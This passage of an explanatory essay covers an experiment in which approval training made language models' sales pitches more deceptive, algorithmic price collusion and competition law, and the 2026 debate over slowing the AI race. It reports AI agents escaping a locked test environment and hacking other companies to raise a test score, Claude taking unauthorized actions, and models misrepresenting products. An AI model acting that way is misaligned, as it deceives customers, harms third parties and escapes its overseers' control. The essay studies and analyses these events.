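The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales increase raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57 per cent, but their win rate barely rose. The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, but not that dishonesty causes it to win more often.

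El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This suggests that the descriptions gained appeal with people as well as with the simulated audience. But the experiment left out much of real competition, such as rival firms changing their strategies in response, customers returning misdescribed products, and lawsuits. A developer could change what the training selects by scoring messages for accuracy as well as appeal, but a firm that did so might lose sales to one that didn't.

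### Whether the law can reach an outcome without an agreement

Competition law is a practical test of whether institutions can correct such outcomes. It has traditionally focused on agreements between firms, partly because nobody can observe the pricing rule a manager has in mind. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm that adopted pricing software on its own would not break the competition laws of most countries, even if this raised prices.

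American courts and legislatures have since taken different approaches to pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court rejected hotel guests' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. It held that the licences did not by themselves restrain trade, and the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage, whose software recommends rents, from using competing landlords' recent private data in its recommendations.

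Since December 2025, New York has gone further by barring landlords from knowingly setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data, even if the landlords have not agreed on anything. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry and makes it easier to bring a case, but it still applies only where there is an agreement or coercion.

These measures deal with shared software and pooled data. Two firms each running its own program on public prices, like the firms in Calvano's simulation, would probably not violate any of them. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) identifies a related gap, in which firms that choose similar models may end up with similar prices without communicating. Enforcers expect firms to understand their tools. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026,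 "'The model did it' is not compliance." But his speech was about how firms should supervise their software, and it did not make high prices illegal.

Regulators can at least test pricing software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated market, which it could not do with a manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before firms use them and flagging those that retaliate against price cuts.

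The difficulty is that honest competitors also match a rival's price cuts. Some programs raise prices without retaliating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes prices close to a monopolist's that arise without any threat written into the strategies, and Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple programs that respond to rivals can raise prices even when firms compete. A language model may have no written pricing rule to inspect, and testing it with one set of instructions gives little evidence of how it will behave with another.

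A legislature can instead change the rules of the market without deciding whether anyone colluded. In 2011 Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Such a rule applies equally whether a manager, a Q-learning program or a language model sets the price. It may or may not lower prices, but a government can measure the effect and repeal the rule if it fails. In that respect, prices set by software can still be controlled collectively, even where competition law has a gap.

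### From laboratory markets to whole societies

The experiments show that programs can produce high prices, a shared convention or more disinformation without anyone programming them to. They do not show how often this happens in real economies. The German study covers only one market, and the researchers had to infer who used the software.

In these experiments, simulated customers cannot organize a boycott, as Israeli shoppers did over cottage cheese, or vote for a party that promises a new law. The programs' owners cannot lobby against that law either. Leaving out people's responses may make harm look more likely than it is, and leaving out the owners' responses may make the harm look easier to correct, but nobody knows which omission matters more.

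The researchers also had much more control than any government has. They could stop a run, return to an earlier period and change one sentence, so none of the experiments tested whether people could lose the ability to intervene. A driver who pays an extra cent for petrol loses a little money but no political influence.

An experiment could test the disempowerment hypothesis more directly by having people play a regulator that tries to lower prices after the firms have come to rely on their programs. Researchers could then give the regulator advice from the same kind of model, or make its budget depend on the firms' profits, and see whether it corrected high prices more slowly, as the hypothesis implies.

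## Whether the AI race is a choice or a constraint

The companies building the most advanced AI systems are in much the same position as the ten firms deciding whether to automate their safety checks, except that many of the AI companies' leaders say publicly that everyone should slow down. Some of these companies did slow down for a while in 2026. Their behavior is evidence of how much freedom competitors have when they say they have very little.

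### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

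The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

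In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called outright for a slowdown. Amodei's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He argued that researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

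He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump called the whole thing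 a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Rodriguez (2026) gives the usual explanation for the race in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Each week that one company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

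Anthropic made a related change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

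Anthropic's old pledge depended only on how dangerous its models were and how good its safeguards were, but the new policy also depends on how advanced its rivals are. If two companies are level and both follow such a policy, neither will pause, although a company that was far ahead would have to consider pausing. The policy therefore restrains a company least when the race is closest. Both companies were also preparing for what rivals might do, whether or not any had done it yet, which is an example of what Dafoe called vicarious selection.

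In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a company stopped work entirely, its rivals would probably overtake it within months and would go on building the systems it feared. Still, a company that can't stop may be able to slow down a little.

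### What they did without an agreement

OpenAI slowed some of its work in August and September, though no general agreement required it to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. In September, according to Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

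Anthropic also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Still, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping". On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continued.

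These delays were short. By early December, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was calling GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. But the delays refute the claim that competition leaves a company no control over its own pace. Amodei's change of mind is further evidence. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei considered slowing down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was calling for a slowdown, even though the autocracies were still there.

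Losing some of its lead did not ruin Anthropic either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest stock market launch in history.

Governments have even more freedom to slow down than companies do. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could bind them all. The main objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models' outputs and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If this saves them about six months and American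 companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers have less to learn from and the gap may hardly change.

Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead over Chinese developers, though probably not eliminate it. These are estimates, and Chinese developers might respond to a slowdown by doing more original research. But if the estimates are roughly right, competition constrains a single company much more than it constrains the United States.

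### How talk of a race can start one

Scholars have warned since at least 2018 that describing AI development as a race can make it more like one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the description makes safety measures and cooperation between research groups less likely, whether or not a race is under way.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, and so to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many who promote the story stand to gain from it through investments or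 looser regulation, and the actual race to build human-level AI is mostly between American companies.

This claim is more precise than saying that the race is imaginary. American companies would keep competing even if nobody mentioned China again, but the story of a race with China gives the one government that could restrain them a reason not to. Some officials clearly believe the story, since *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account of private talks with President Biden's senior staff in which every risk was weighed against the danger of China getting ahead.

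The scholars' claim is also hard to test, because a government that feared a real rival would talk the same way. It would help to know whether Chinese spending and official plans changed before or after American speeches about a race.

### Two kinds of race

Developers who say they would slow down if others did are describing what game theorists call an assurance game. Commentators often call the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma instead, like that of the ten firms, where each firm earned more by automating, whatever the others did. The table shows one developer's payoffs in each game, in made-up units.

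| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Dilemma: developer races | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance: developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance: developer races | 3 | 1 |

In the dilemma, the developer races even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, because it wants the rival's customers. In the assurance game, it is worried enough about AI to prefer that both slow down, and races only because it fears that the other will. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is better when

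4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > ½

Talk could therefore start a race. If an alarming speech lowers each developer's estimate of *p* from 60 to 40 per cent, both will race, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Trust is also harder with more rivals. Suppose a slowdown is worth joining only if every rival joins, and a developer needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that they all will. The confidence it needs in each rival is then just over 50 per cent with one rival, about 84 per cent with four who decide independently (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), and about 93 per cent with nine. So a handful of AI companies should find it easier to trust one another than the ten firms would. They can also meet in one room, and they deal with one another every year. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the July letter "helps establish common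 knowledge", which is what players in an assurance game most need.

AI developers are in a worse position in another respect, because they may be unable to enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate. Firms that choose every year can do this, but only if the later years resemble the first. A developer who expects recursive self-improvement may think that whoever breaks an agreement will get so far ahead that nobody can retaliate.

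The expectation that AI will give its owner a permanent advantage could also be a reason not to race, because a technology that powerful might well be too powerful for its owner to control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating for the United States, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If national leaders came to accept these arguments, the dilemma would become an assurance game, even if they remained just as selfish.

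The ten-firm model is therefore right about AI companies in one important way: a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost and removes only part of the danger. But the model is a poor guide to how hard it would be for companies to agree, and it leaves out the public, which would share the harm and might also be hurt by a badly designed agreement, much as customers are hurt by a cartel.

### Whether they mean it

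Critics have doubted the developers' sincerity for years. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that Clark was using fear to get rules that suited his company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe Anthropic's call in June was genuine.

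AI developers could profit from a slowdown. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the AI executive Maya Mikhailov argues that most business customers do not use the newest models, so developers could save billions on training and sell the models they already have. She adds that a slowdown invites regulation of cheaper open and Chinese models. But a financial motive is weak evidence of insincerity, because people can profit from a position they sincerely hold.

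A company's actions are better evidence than its statements when they involve a sacrifice. Anthropic seems to have lost part of its lead by holding Mythos back. The postponement in November is harder to interpret. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, that the models then on sale arrived on schedule, and that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the news. An index was adding the company that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real, but we can infer little from this about the reasons for it.

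Another way to judge is to ask what a developer would do if its stated obstacle to pausing disappeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he also values AI's benefits and believes that people can build it safely. In a reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, Anthropic keeps going partly because it prefers to, and not only because of its rivals.

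Sincere and insincere developers can behave identically while no enforceable agreement is on offer. Their behavior would differ once a legislature proposed a binding rule that covered all of them and burdened the leaders at least as much as the followers. Their lobbyists' comments on the details would then be worth watching.

### What human direction would require

People could be said to direct the pace of AI if they had shared information about what developers were doing, a procedure for deciding how fast to go, ways to verify compliance and enforce the decision, and the power to reverse it. Many would probably use that power. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so the current pace is faster than most of them want.

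Even shared information is hard to get, because people disagree about how to measure the frontier, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ModelTalk that nobody can. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each next word or word-piece)

A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A regulator could in principle limit how fast perplexity falls, but comparing companies would require the same test text, divided into pieces the same way. OpenAI's measure also applies to base models, so it would miss abilities that reinforcement learning adds later.

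*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers pause or resume training together, depending on how their models did in safety evaluations. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since agreements between rivals to produce less can violate it.

Verification has begun but is incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Embedded evaluators could provide this, but Mowshowitz says the companies are not giving them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

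On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Auditors can help with information and verification. But the accord is voluntary, and each board committee can decide only for its own company. The accord doesn't give the signatories a way to set a common pace or punish a company that exceeds it.

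Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could give both governments new information, and the dialogue gives them a place to negotiate. Neither is a decision about how fast to develop AI, so there is nothing yet to verify or enforce.

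In his November essay Amodei asked for a law instead. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and UA.News reports that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every leading developer. If a company normally takes *T* months to build each model with the help of the last one, and must wait *w* months first, its pace falls to

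*T* / (*T* + *w*)

of what it was. A three-month wait would cut the pace to 80 per cent if each model took a year, but to 25 per cent if automated research had shortened that to a month. (Exempt work would make the real effect smaller.) The rule would therefore slow developers most when they were moving fastest.

| | White House accord | US–China dialogue | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
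| Shared information | Some, from auditors | Reports of incidents | Risk assessments and evaluators |
| Decision procedure | Each company for itself | Talks only | Congress and a regulator |
| Verification | Auditors | No | Audits and evaluators |
| Enforcement | No | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Power to reverse | Each company for itself | No | For rules, but only partly for models |

The last row needs two answers for the law because Congress could repeal a waiting period within weeks, but nobody can recall a model once its files are public or a foreign government has stolen them. A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, though patients could not recover the time they spent waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner.

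The law was only a proposal when Amodei published it, and it would not bind China. American limits on selling advanced chips to China could encourage it to join an agreement if joining would loosen them, much as trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Amodei wants to negotiate with China and keep the limits. Keeping them protects the American lead but gives China less reason to sign.
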